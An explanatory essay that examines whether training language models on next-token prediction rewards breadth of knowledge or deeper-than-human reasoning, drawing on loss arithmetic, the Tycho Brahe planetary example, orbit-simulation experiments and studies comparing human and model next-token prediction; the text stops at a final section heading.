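# Does predicting human text reward wide knowledge or deep reasoning?

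## The question and the two answers

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token a little more probable. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example "The Earth revolves around the". A good model puts most of its probability on "sun" and very little on unrelated words.

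People wrote nearly all of the text that language models are trained to predict, and each of them was expert in something and ignorant of most other things. A common argument concludes that a model cannot become more capable than the cleverest of these writers. The 2026 essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects that argument, which could be wrong in two different ways. A model might have more breadth, pooling what millions of writers know so that it outdoes each of them overall but none of them at their own trade. Or it might have more depth, reasoning further than any of them could. A good prediction score does not by itself show which of the two a model has.

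### How training scores a prediction

Developers call the score the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/1024 gives 10. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that loss also measures compression. A program that stores text using the model's probabilities needs about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text.

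Loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose six in ten writers give the right date for a battle and the other four all give the same wrong one. A model gets the lowest average loss by assigning a probability of 0.6 to the right date and 0.4 to the wrong one. If it assigned all the probability to the right date, its loss would be infinite the first time a writer gave the wrong one.

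A base model has been trained only to predict text, while commercial chatbots have had further training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their finished versions and lists the later training stages for several. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, was next trained to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and finally with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. A chatbot's abilities are therefore uncertain evidence of what it learned from prediction.

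A model produces each token with one forward pass, a fixed amount of computation through a fixed stack of layers. This limits depth because, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, information can take only as many sequential steps in a pass as there are layers. A longer input gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. The model gets more steps only by writing a token and reading it back in, as it does in a chain of thought, the intermediate working it writes before its answer.

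He and colleagues tested this by having small models multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group (a set of operations, such as reorderings of five objects, that combine by fixed rules). Each step of this task depends on the one before. Models that wrote down the running product solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. Models that had to answer at once failed as the sequences grew, and adding layers only raised the length at which they failed. A base model in training also has to answer at once whenever an author left out the intermediate steps, so it has one pass to predict a word that the author may have spent an afternoon on.

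### Breadth and depth

A model has breadth when it holds the knowledge and skills of many authors at once without exceeding any of them in that author's own field. It has depth when it solves problems that no author could solve even with every relevant fact. To test which of the two explains a model's success on a problem, we can give the author best placed to solve it every fact they lack. The model's advantage was breadth if the author then succeeds, however long that takes, and depth if the author still fails.

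To see how much breadth alone can help, suppose the training text has just two authors, a lawyer and a chemist, and count only the technical tokens. When predicting text in their own field, each has a loss of 2 bits per token, which means giving the right token a probability of 1/4. In the other's field, each has a loss of 10 bits per token, which means a probability of about one in a thousand. On text that is half law and half chemistry, each averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6 bits, while a model that knows law as well as the lawyer and chemistry as well as the chemist averages 2 bits.

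A four-bit advantage means that the model typically gives the right token sixteen times the probability that either expert does. Yet it predicts exactly as well as the lawyer on a point of law and exactly as well as the chemist on a reaction, and it reasons no better than either. A model can therefore beat every human at predicting text by a wide margin without deep reasoning.

Real text shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built language models with a separate block of parameters, called an expert, for each of eight kinds of text, including American court opinions and medical papers. They could switch off one expert and measure how much worse the model's predictions became. In their smallest model, switching off the legal expert raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9, or from about 3.2 to 4.4 bits per token. Switching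 off the medical expert raised perplexity on medical papers from 12.4 to 18.6, or from about 3.6 to 4.2 bits. These increases are well short of 8 bits, presumably because most words in a court opinion are ordinary English, which the other seven experts can predict. The model was tiny by current standards, but specialist knowledge clearly reduced its loss by a good deal.

### What it costs to work out who is writing

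The two-field model isn't told whether the next sentence comes from the lawyer or the chemist, and real training text has millions of authors. If it were hard to work out who is writing, pooling the writers' knowledge would help much less than the example suggests.

It is cheap, and the proof is short. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models a document as the result of two draws: first a hidden context, then the words, with probabilities that depend on the context. Let the hidden context be the author. Say there are *K* authors, and let *P*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that author *i*'s predictions, multiplied together token by token, give to the whole document *x*. A predictor that simply averages the authors gives the document the probability

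$$M(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i(x)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the author who fits the document best. Hence *M*(*x*) ≥ *P*_best(*x*)/*K*. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns probabilities into losses:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P_{\text{best}}(x) + \log_2 K$$

The averaging predictor's total loss over a document is therefore at most log₂ *K* bits higher than that of the best-fitting author. For a million authors, the difference is at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. By comparison, the lawyer and the chemist stood to gain 4 bits per technical token from pooling.

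Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*, proves the same bound for any sequence, with no assumption about where the text came from. He also shows that, at each token, the average weights each author's next prediction by how well that author has predicted the document so far, which is Bayes' rule. The lawyer and the chemist each start with a weight of one half. After one legal term, to which the lawyer gave probability 1/4 and the chemist 1/1024, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the lawyer. After two such terms, they are 65,536 to 1.

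The proof compares the average only with the best *single* author of each document. In a patent dispute that keeps moving between law and chemistry, even that author loses 6 bits per technical token. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) addresses this problem, where different experts predict best at different times. The remedy is to average over predictors that switch authors partway through. With 1,000 tokens, two authors and five switches, there are about 16 trillion ways to place the switches. Log₂ of 16 trillion is about 44, so the average loses at most about 0.04 bits per token more than the best of these predictors.

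Measurements suggest that a trained network does something close to this calculation, although the reasoning above does not prove it. Gururangan and colleagues also trained ordinary models with and without a label at the start of each text naming its kind. The label lowered average perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2 in the smallest model and from 13.6 to 13.4 in one ten times larger, or by roughly 0.05 and 0.02 bits per token. It brought no gain at the two sizes in between, which suggests that the models could mostly identify the kind of text without it.

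Current models can sometimes identify the individual author of a text. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the likeliest author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. It also named her from a school progress report and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, though a published book may well have been in the training text. The model failed to identify people with little public writing. When Piper tried a friend's messages, it named other members of the same circle. Such a mistake would do little harm to next-word prediction, because when friends write alike, one friend's writing is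 a good guide to the other's next word.

### Denoising, selection and composition

A model that pools what its authors wrote can outscore all of them on a test without reasoning more deeply than any of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In denoising, authors make separate mistakes that cancel out, so the most common answer is right more often than any one author. In selection, the model answers each question as the author who is expert in it would, answering cryptography questions like the cryptographer and international law questions like the lawyer. In composition, which the paper calls skill generalization, the model combines facts that different authors know to answer a question none of them could answer alone, as when a cryptographer and a lawyer work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

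Denoising, selection and composition each depend on a condition. Denoising needs independent errors, and it also depends on how the answer is chosen. A base model trained on the battle dates above still gives the wrong date 40% of the time if it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. It is more accurate than the people who wrote its training text only if it always gives the most likely answer. The best-known test of this uses chess models trained on the games of weak players. Selection needs experts to write more about their own subject than other people do. Where confident amateurs outnumber the lawyers, the most likely answer is the amateurs'. Composition needs the facts to fit together in a way the model has learned to use. Abreu and colleagues test this with simulated experts.

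None of the three amounts to depth under the test of handing over the facts. The author who slipped could have got it right on another day, and the lawyer could answer the chemist's question with the chemist's knowledge. Composition is the closest to depth, because joining two facts is itself reasoning. The model's advantage is still breadth if an author who was given both facts could join them, but it becomes depth if no author could.

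### What the author saw and thought

The mixture bound still allows deep reasoning to improve prediction. It guarantees that the average does nearly as well as the best of the authors' predictions, but it doesn't limit how good those predictions could be. A lawyer reading another lawyer's brief can predict it moderately well, but the lawyer who wrote it was almost certain of each next word, having read the file, interviewed the client and thought about the case for a week.

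An author's distribution may or may not be defined to include what the author observed and thought before writing. If it is, averaging the authors gives the lowest possible loss, and deeper reasoning can't lower it further. But a predictor has only the text, so it must use the words so far to estimate what the author saw and concluded. The better that estimate, the lower the loss, and nothing in the arithmetic limits the improvement to the level of the best human reader.

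Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. His example was a list that might exist somewhere on the internet, in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. A predictor who cannot factor and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes loses about 4.4 bits on the next number, while one who can factor loses none if the smaller prime always comes first. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, even the person who made the list could not factor the product from the product alone. A model that predicted such a list would pass the test for depth, though Yudkowsky did not expect any model to do so.

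Most of the thinking that text leaves out is more ordinary than that. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treated web text as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking and tried to restore that thinking. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages of mathematical web text, then trained a small model on the passages with these additions. The small model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw text. But training on paraphrases in a step-by-step style already reached 19.4%, and the added reasoning came from a stronger model. The small model also improved over three rounds of training on reasoning it had written itself. The experiment supports the claim that finished text leaves out steps a predictor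 could use. It isn't evidence of deep reasoning, because people could have written down all of these steps.

Lacking an observation that the writer had can matter just as much. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in which doctors keep case notes on a disease they do not understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, which the doctor records. The doctor could measure the fever with a thermometer, but predicting it from the earlier notes takes some understanding of how the disease progresses. A predictor that worked out a correct theory of the disease would have a lower loss than one that had merely noticed that coughs and fevers tend to appear together. If none of the doctors could have found that theory from all the notes, the predictor has depth.

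### The lowest loss, the trained model and the finished system

People arguing about these examples often fail to distinguish between what the lowest possible loss requires, what training finds, and what a finished system can do.

The prime number example shows that reaching the lowest possible loss would take abilities far beyond any author's. Commenters who disputed Yudkowsky's essay mostly accepted this, but they objected to the further claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", which one of them thought the examples did not support. *quick thoughts on language models* makes the more useful objection that the examples show what abilities perfect prediction would require, but leave it unclear whether scaling up current models would get anywhere near it.

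Training favors the abilities that most reduce average prediction loss. Suppose that one token in a million follows from a hard factoring problem, and that solving it reduces the loss on that token by 20 bits. Averaged over all the text, the ability saves 0.00002 bits per token. If one token in a hundred is a technical term on which specialist knowledge saves 4 bits, that knowledge saves an average of 0.04 bits per token, two thousand times as much. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is probably real, so a model of limited size with one forward pass per token is likely to learn the vocabulary and not the factoring. Training is more likely to produce deep reasoning where a single piece of reasoning improves many predictions, as a theory of a common disease would.

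The training task also doesn't determine what goes on inside the model. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares it to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The comparison refutes the claim that a text predictor cannot really be reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model reasons better than the people who wrote its training text.

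A finished system also has later training and a chain of thought as long as its developers allow. When He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task, in human working time, models can complete without writing out any reasoning. That length has been doubling about half as fast as an earlier study found for software tasks with a chain of thought. Redwood Research attributes most of the gain in capability since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to written-out reasoning, and a smaller share to additional reasoning inside a single forward pass. When such a system proves a theorem, the proof shows what the whole system can do, but we need other evidence to tell how much of that ability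 came from predicting text.

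## Planetary records: predicting what the writer could not explain

People often write down things they cannot explain. The doctors in the previous section recorded fevers without understanding the disease, and astronomers recorded the positions of planets for centuries before anyone knew why the planets moved as they did. Such records are the main reason to think that predicting human text could reward deep reasoning, because a model can predict them better by understanding something the writer did not.

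### Tycho Brahe's journal

The best-known example comes from *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years measuring the positions of the planets but never found the laws that govern their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's measurements to show that planets move in ellipses, and Kepler's work helped Isaac Newton develop the theory of gravitation.

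Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has read only text written up to 1601, the year Brahe died, and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it turns and moves backwards for a couple of months. Working out when Mars would turn would lower the AI's loss, so training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI did this, even though Brahe could not have explained how to do it.

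Brahe's records are a clearer example than the list of prime numbers, whose author knew the factors and wrote the product first. Brahe did not know the answer in advance. He recorded what he saw, so his ability doesn't limit how well a model could predict the next entry. Some of the improvement in prediction would require no discovery, though. Astronomers had been publishing tables of planetary motion since antiquity, and a model that had read them could predict roughly when Mars would appear to reverse direction.

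Whether finding the law would count as depth depends on which law the model found. Brahe did not find the ellipse in his own measurements, but Kepler found it in them after years of calculation by hand. Kepler had already published a book on the planets in 1596, so he would be one of the writers in the training text. A model that found the ellipse would therefore show only breadth by the test of handing over the facts. Finding Newton's law of gravitation would show depth, since no writer of the time came close to it. Training would give the model the same kind of incentive to find either law, because the loss depends on where Mars is, not on who could have worked it out.

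### Sutskever's claim and Yudkowsky's essay

The argument is older than the Brahe example. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever replied, "I challenge the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance." He reasoned that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. This only works if the model has learned what separates better reasoning from worse and can extrapolate beyond the best reasoner in its training data. Otherwise it will produce what ordinary writers imagine a wise person would say.

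Another remark of Sutskever's is closer to the Brahe example. According to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023), Sutskever said that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Yudkowsky's own examples were the results sections of scientific papers and news reports. A scientist observes the result of an experiment and writes it down, but a predictor that has read only the methods section has to work out the result. Researchers have since compared models with human experts on this task. Similarly, a journalist can report an event that nobody was clever enough to forecast. Games between chess engines are another such record, since the people who post them online could not have found the moves.

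These examples also involve a good deal of chance. An experiment's exact result depends partly on which patients happened to enroll, and Brahe's instruments had errors. No theory can reduce the loss below the minimum set by this randomness, so a record may reward deep reasoning very little even if its writer could not predict it.

### What the law is worth in bits

Made-up numbers can illustrate how large the reward might be. Suppose Brahe rounds each position to the nearest arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. One model narrows the position of Mars to a range of 60 arcminutes, about twice the width of the full moon, and treats every value in the range as equally likely. It gives the true value a probability of 1/60, so its loss on the entry is log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. A model with a better theory narrows the range to 4 arcminutes, so its loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The better theory lowers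 the loss by 3.9 bits per entry, about as much as specialist knowledge did for a technical term in the previous section.

But there are far fewer of these entries than there are technical terms. If the training text has a trillion tokens and 10,000 of them are positions of Mars, the average saving is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 3.9}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00000004 \text{ bits per token,}$$

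or about four hundred-millionths of a bit. In the previous section's example, specialist knowledge saved 0.04 bits per token, a million times as much. The reward for finding the law is real, but a model of limited size would gain more from learning almost any common fact.

A law saves more bits if it applies to more of the text. If the same theory of planetary motion improved the predictions of 100 million tokens in almanacs and other astronomers' notebooks by the same amount, the average saving would be 0.0004 bits, which is small but no longer negligible. Over the whole of Brahe's journal, the theory saves 39,000 bits. A program of a few thousand bits could probably calculate the positions, so a search for the shortest encoding of the text would include the theory even if it appeared nowhere else. Training instead makes many small adjustments, each based on a sample of the text, and most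 samples would contain no positions of Mars.

The reward for a discovery also disappears once somebody publishes it. A modern model can read Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, so it learns the law as a fact, which adds to its breadth of knowledge. Only patterns that nobody has explained still reward deep reasoning. This is one reason to train models only on old books, as some researchers now do.

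Larger models trained on more text can make rarer and smaller improvements in prediction, but it is unclear how far these improvements go. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what AI can do. This is compatible with his 2023 claim, which was about what prediction could achieve, not how much scale it would take.

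### The dispute under Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky ended his essay by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of predicting internet text is harder than being an actual human. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report next, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, a friend of Kulveit's had helped to analyze the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, and predicting what the detectors would show took a model of particle physics. Neither people nor language models come anywhere near perfect prediction.

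Kulveit thought we should ask instead how a system uses its limited computation. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, but we learn very little about a person from knowing that they would like to. A language model would likewise lower its loss by predicting each writer's random slips, but it would do better to use its limited capacity to predict systematic mistakes. Often the simplest way to do that is to reproduce the thinking that leads to them.

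Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a variant of rock paper scissors. Each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in one sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the encrypted move and guesses still wins a third of the time. If a trained system wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

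Yudkowsky replied that the essay was meant to rebut a simpler argument, that models trained to imitate human text cannot get smarter than the text. He agreed that it would be false to call the models' task harder than the human one when both are done perfectly. In a later review of the essay, one defender wrote that its point was that the objective "doesn't stop incentivizing higher capabilities" once a model reaches human level. The defender was answering a critic who accepted that claim and objected only to the essay's comparison of the two tasks.

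So both sides agreed that the incentive exists, and a reward of four hundred-millionths of a bit is consistent with everything either side said. Kulveit's objection matters more for predicting what a particular model will learn.

Christiano also asked whether a model reasons in order to predict what a person will write, or reasons *by* predicting what a person would write. The loss alone cannot settle this, but we could test it by asking the model directly how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a person thinking through the story step by step. If the second answer is better, part of the model's ability comes from steps it copied from people. In Brahe's case, a model could calculate an orbit that no astronomer knew of, or it could follow an astronomer's procedure for using the tables and match the astronomer's accuracy, perhaps with fewer slips. Christiano expected perfect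 prediction to require the first kind of reasoning, but he thought AI would transform the world long before prediction became perfect, so we have to find out by experiment which kind a given model uses.

### A transformer trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn the positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens, only to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

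It did this extremely well, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times lower than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times lower.

To test whether the model had also learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned related tasks. Someone who understands mechanics needs only a few examples to work out a new quantity that depends on masses, positions and velocities. They trained the model a little further on 100 small sets of such examples and checked how it extended each set to new orbits. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

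They then tested it on gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples and never found Newton's. Three of the five formulas left out distance altogether, and one of those made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search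 recovered Newton's law all five times.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa concluded that even for basic mechanics there seems to be "a long way to go". Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result, and a note in *If Anyone Builds It* cites studies of models trained on orbits as evidence that current systems cannot yet exceed their teachers in this way.

But the failure is weaker evidence against the Brahe argument than it seems, because the model could predict perfectly without Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a model could predict every later position from each orbit's shape and timing. Real planets disturb one another's orbits, and predicting those small deviations takes a theory of force. The simulated records contained no such deviations, so learning such a theory would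 not have improved the model's predictions.

Mass posed a similar problem. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the model could hardly learn it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training. They also trained another model on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the positions do carry information about both masses. The formula was still wrong, with a force that fell off exponentially with distance. The missing masses therefore cannot explain the whole failure, but even in this version an ellipse was enough to predict the motion.

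A small test of chatbots raises a doubt about the method itself. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates from five solar systems, along with the strength of the force at 10 of the 450 points in each. They asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, and they could have stated it on request, so a model that can state a law can still fail to apply it to unlabeled numbers. All three models date from 2025, and current ones might do much better.

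### Changing the set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. At the start of training, bin 3,000 and bin 3,001 are as unrelated as any two words, and the model has to learn from the data that they are neighbors. The trained model that Vafa's team released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read each coordinate off the model's internal representation of its token, the fit had an R² of 0.86. Without exact positions, a model can hardly calculate the distance between the planets. A language model would have the same difficulty with Brahe's journal, since it also receives numbers as tokens.

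Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as a model predicted from its own earlier predictions, so simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this. The improved models predicted orbits better than models that used tokens, regardless of how much training data they had.

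The researchers then varied how many past positions the model could see. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the interval is short and the star's pull is known. To find out what a model was calculating, the researchers used linear probes, which try to read off a quantity as a weighted sum of the model's internal values. The model that saw only two past positions worked more like Newton, in that the probes could read off the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. The model that saw 100 positions worked more like Kepler. The fit for force fell to about 0.9, but the probes could read off the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

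The Kepler-like model also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This counts against the argument that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, since the model with the lower error had learned the less fundamental theory. The model calculated forces accurately only when the researchers withheld most of the record, and they knew in advance that two positions would be enough. In their simulation the star never moved and always had the same strength of pull, so the law was simpler than the one Vafa's model had failed to show.

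### Looking inside without retraining

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argued that Vafa's test had damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal values. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. When they trained the whole model further on force examples, as Vafa's team had, the correlation was 0.05.

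They also found a likely cause. Every star in the examples used for this further training had the same mass, while the original orbits had covered a wide range. During the further training, the model's internal values became less closely related to speed and distance, which are needed to calculate force. The same kind of training could also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original models predicted badly and a probe found almost no trace of the energy law. Further training raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, but only because the model learned the answer during that training.

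A probe can find information that the model never uses, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out in their original paper. Researchers also have to know the true force to fit the probe. Internò and colleagues showed that a probe applied to the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the model must have done some of the computation. But the readings from the probe applied to the model were still off by about 25% on average, and the formula that described them was an inverse-square term plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. The model therefore contained only an approximation of Newton's law.

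*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a more exact result from a different kind of model, which predicts its own internal summaries of the data instead of tokens. The researchers trained it on simulated positions and velocities, then compared the frequencies it learned with the sizes of the orbits. By Kepler's third law, frequency should vary as orbit size to the power −1.5. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, which shows that the model had captured how fast each planet orbits. However, the researchers made the comparison and recognized the law themselves.

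In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether physical knowledge improves the predictions of a model trained on tokens, a question the results above leave open. During training, they gave a next-token model the extra task of outputting each planet's angular momentum, a measure of its orbital motion that stays constant along the orbit. The model did not perform this task when forecasting, but its forecasts were still better than those of a model trained on positions alone. Ordinary next-token training had therefore not fully extracted the useful knowledge available in the positions. However, outputting physical quantities more accurately did not always lead to better long-range forecasts.

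The experiment closest to Brahe's problem used a finished chatbot. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha simulated 30 years of daily observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, as seen from a moving planet like Earth. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, so that it could not just recall Kepler's laws. It worked for 67 minutes and tried many mathematical techniques, many of them unknown in Kepler's time. It got as far as combining two circular motions, which amounts to putting the sun at the center, but it did not find that the planets' orbits were ellipses. Unlike Kepler, it had not been told that the data described planets. Panchekha wondered whether he had made the task too hard by also hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his overall impression was that the task was solvable but beyond this model.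 This was a single run, apparently with a model of the GPT-5 generation, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

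## Humans and models at the same prediction tasks

Researchers have compared models with people by giving both the same text to predict. Even small models that reason badly predict ordinary web text much better than people do, so predicting this text better than people doesn't require reasoning better than they do.

### Guessing the next token of web text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task language models are trained to do. On a website the researchers built, participants saw the start of a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the token most likely to come next. The site then revealed the correct token, and they guessed the one after it. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses in total. Some were staff or advisers at Redwood Research, where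 most of the researchers worked, and the rest came from a Facebook group.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the first guess is right. The players averaged 29%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, scored 56% on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

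The players may have been at a disadvantage because many tokens are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, the gap between players and models narrowed considerably. But this also removed many rare names, which models know far better than people do, so we can't tell how much of the original gap came from unfamiliar fragments and how much from missing knowledge.

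Top-1 accuracy also isn't what training measures, since loss depends on the probability given to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers estimated people's perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 players a passage and two tokens, one from the original text and one generated by a small language model, and asked how likely it was that the first was the real one. A player who answers 80% thinks the first token is four times as likely as the second. Such ratios are enough to recover a probability. If *h*(*y*) is the probability a person gives to the true token *y*, then

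$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

because the probabilities of all the tokens *x* add up to 1. In a language with only three tokens, a player might think each of the other two half as likely as the true one. The sum is then 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so the true token has a probability of 1/2 and the player's loss is 1 bit. For the real vocabulary, the researchers asked about a sample of likely tokens and weighted the answers to stand in for the rest. They also had to assume that all players had the same probabilities in mind.

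People had a higher perplexity than every model in the comparison. The original blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, notes that even a two-layer toy model did better than people. This estimate is rough and less reliable than the top-1 result. Players could choose from only 11 answers, some found the scoring confusing, and the scoring heavily penalizes anyone who says 99% and is wrong. The method can also underestimate players' loss, by up to half a bit per token in tests on models whose true loss was known.

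### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a similar experiment in 1951. His players guessed the next letter of a text until they got it right, and he counted the guesses, so they didn't have to state probabilities. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* gives typical figures of about 80% for the first guess being right and about 7% for the second. A predictor using these figures could assign a probability of 0.8 to the letter the player would guess first and 0.07 to the letter they would guess second. It would lose log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.3 bits, when the first guess was right, and log₂(1/0.07), or about 3.8 bits, when the second was. Averaging this loss over all possible numbers of guesses gives an upper limit on how unpredictable English is, and a related formula gives a lower limit.

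Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney's simulations in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* suggest that the true value is 1.1 or less. Using the 2022 contest's average of 4.5 characters per token, Buck and colleagues converted Shannon's range to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token. On another large collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of about 29 and the larger GPT-J about 12. Both fall within Shannon's range, so his figures do not show that people are worse at prediction than small language models.

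The disagreement has several possible reasons. Shannon's players, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been unusually good or well practiced. They were also reading a single biography of Thomas Jefferson. Shannon worked out the probabilities from his players' record, which in effect calibrated them, whereas the 2022 players had to state their own. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on each letter instead, which penalizes bad calibration. Their estimate was higher than Shannon's and consistent with the 2022 one.

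Commenters on the blog post objected that the players were beginners. People who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with professionals who have trained for years. One commenter also argued that the brain constantly predicts language, perhaps very well, but that people can't use this ability in the guessing game. If so, the contest measured skill at an odd game, and the small models' victory is much weaker evidence that they predict language better than people do.

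Reading times offer a way to measure human prediction without asking anyone to guess, because people read predictable words faster. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies that compare reading times with models' predictions. In early studies, models with a lower loss matched the reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, and the best predictors now match human readers worse because text is much more predictable to them than to people. This makes it unlikely that ordinary readers unconsciously predict text as well as current models do, though it doesn't show how good a reader could become with training.

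### Facts, memory and word choice

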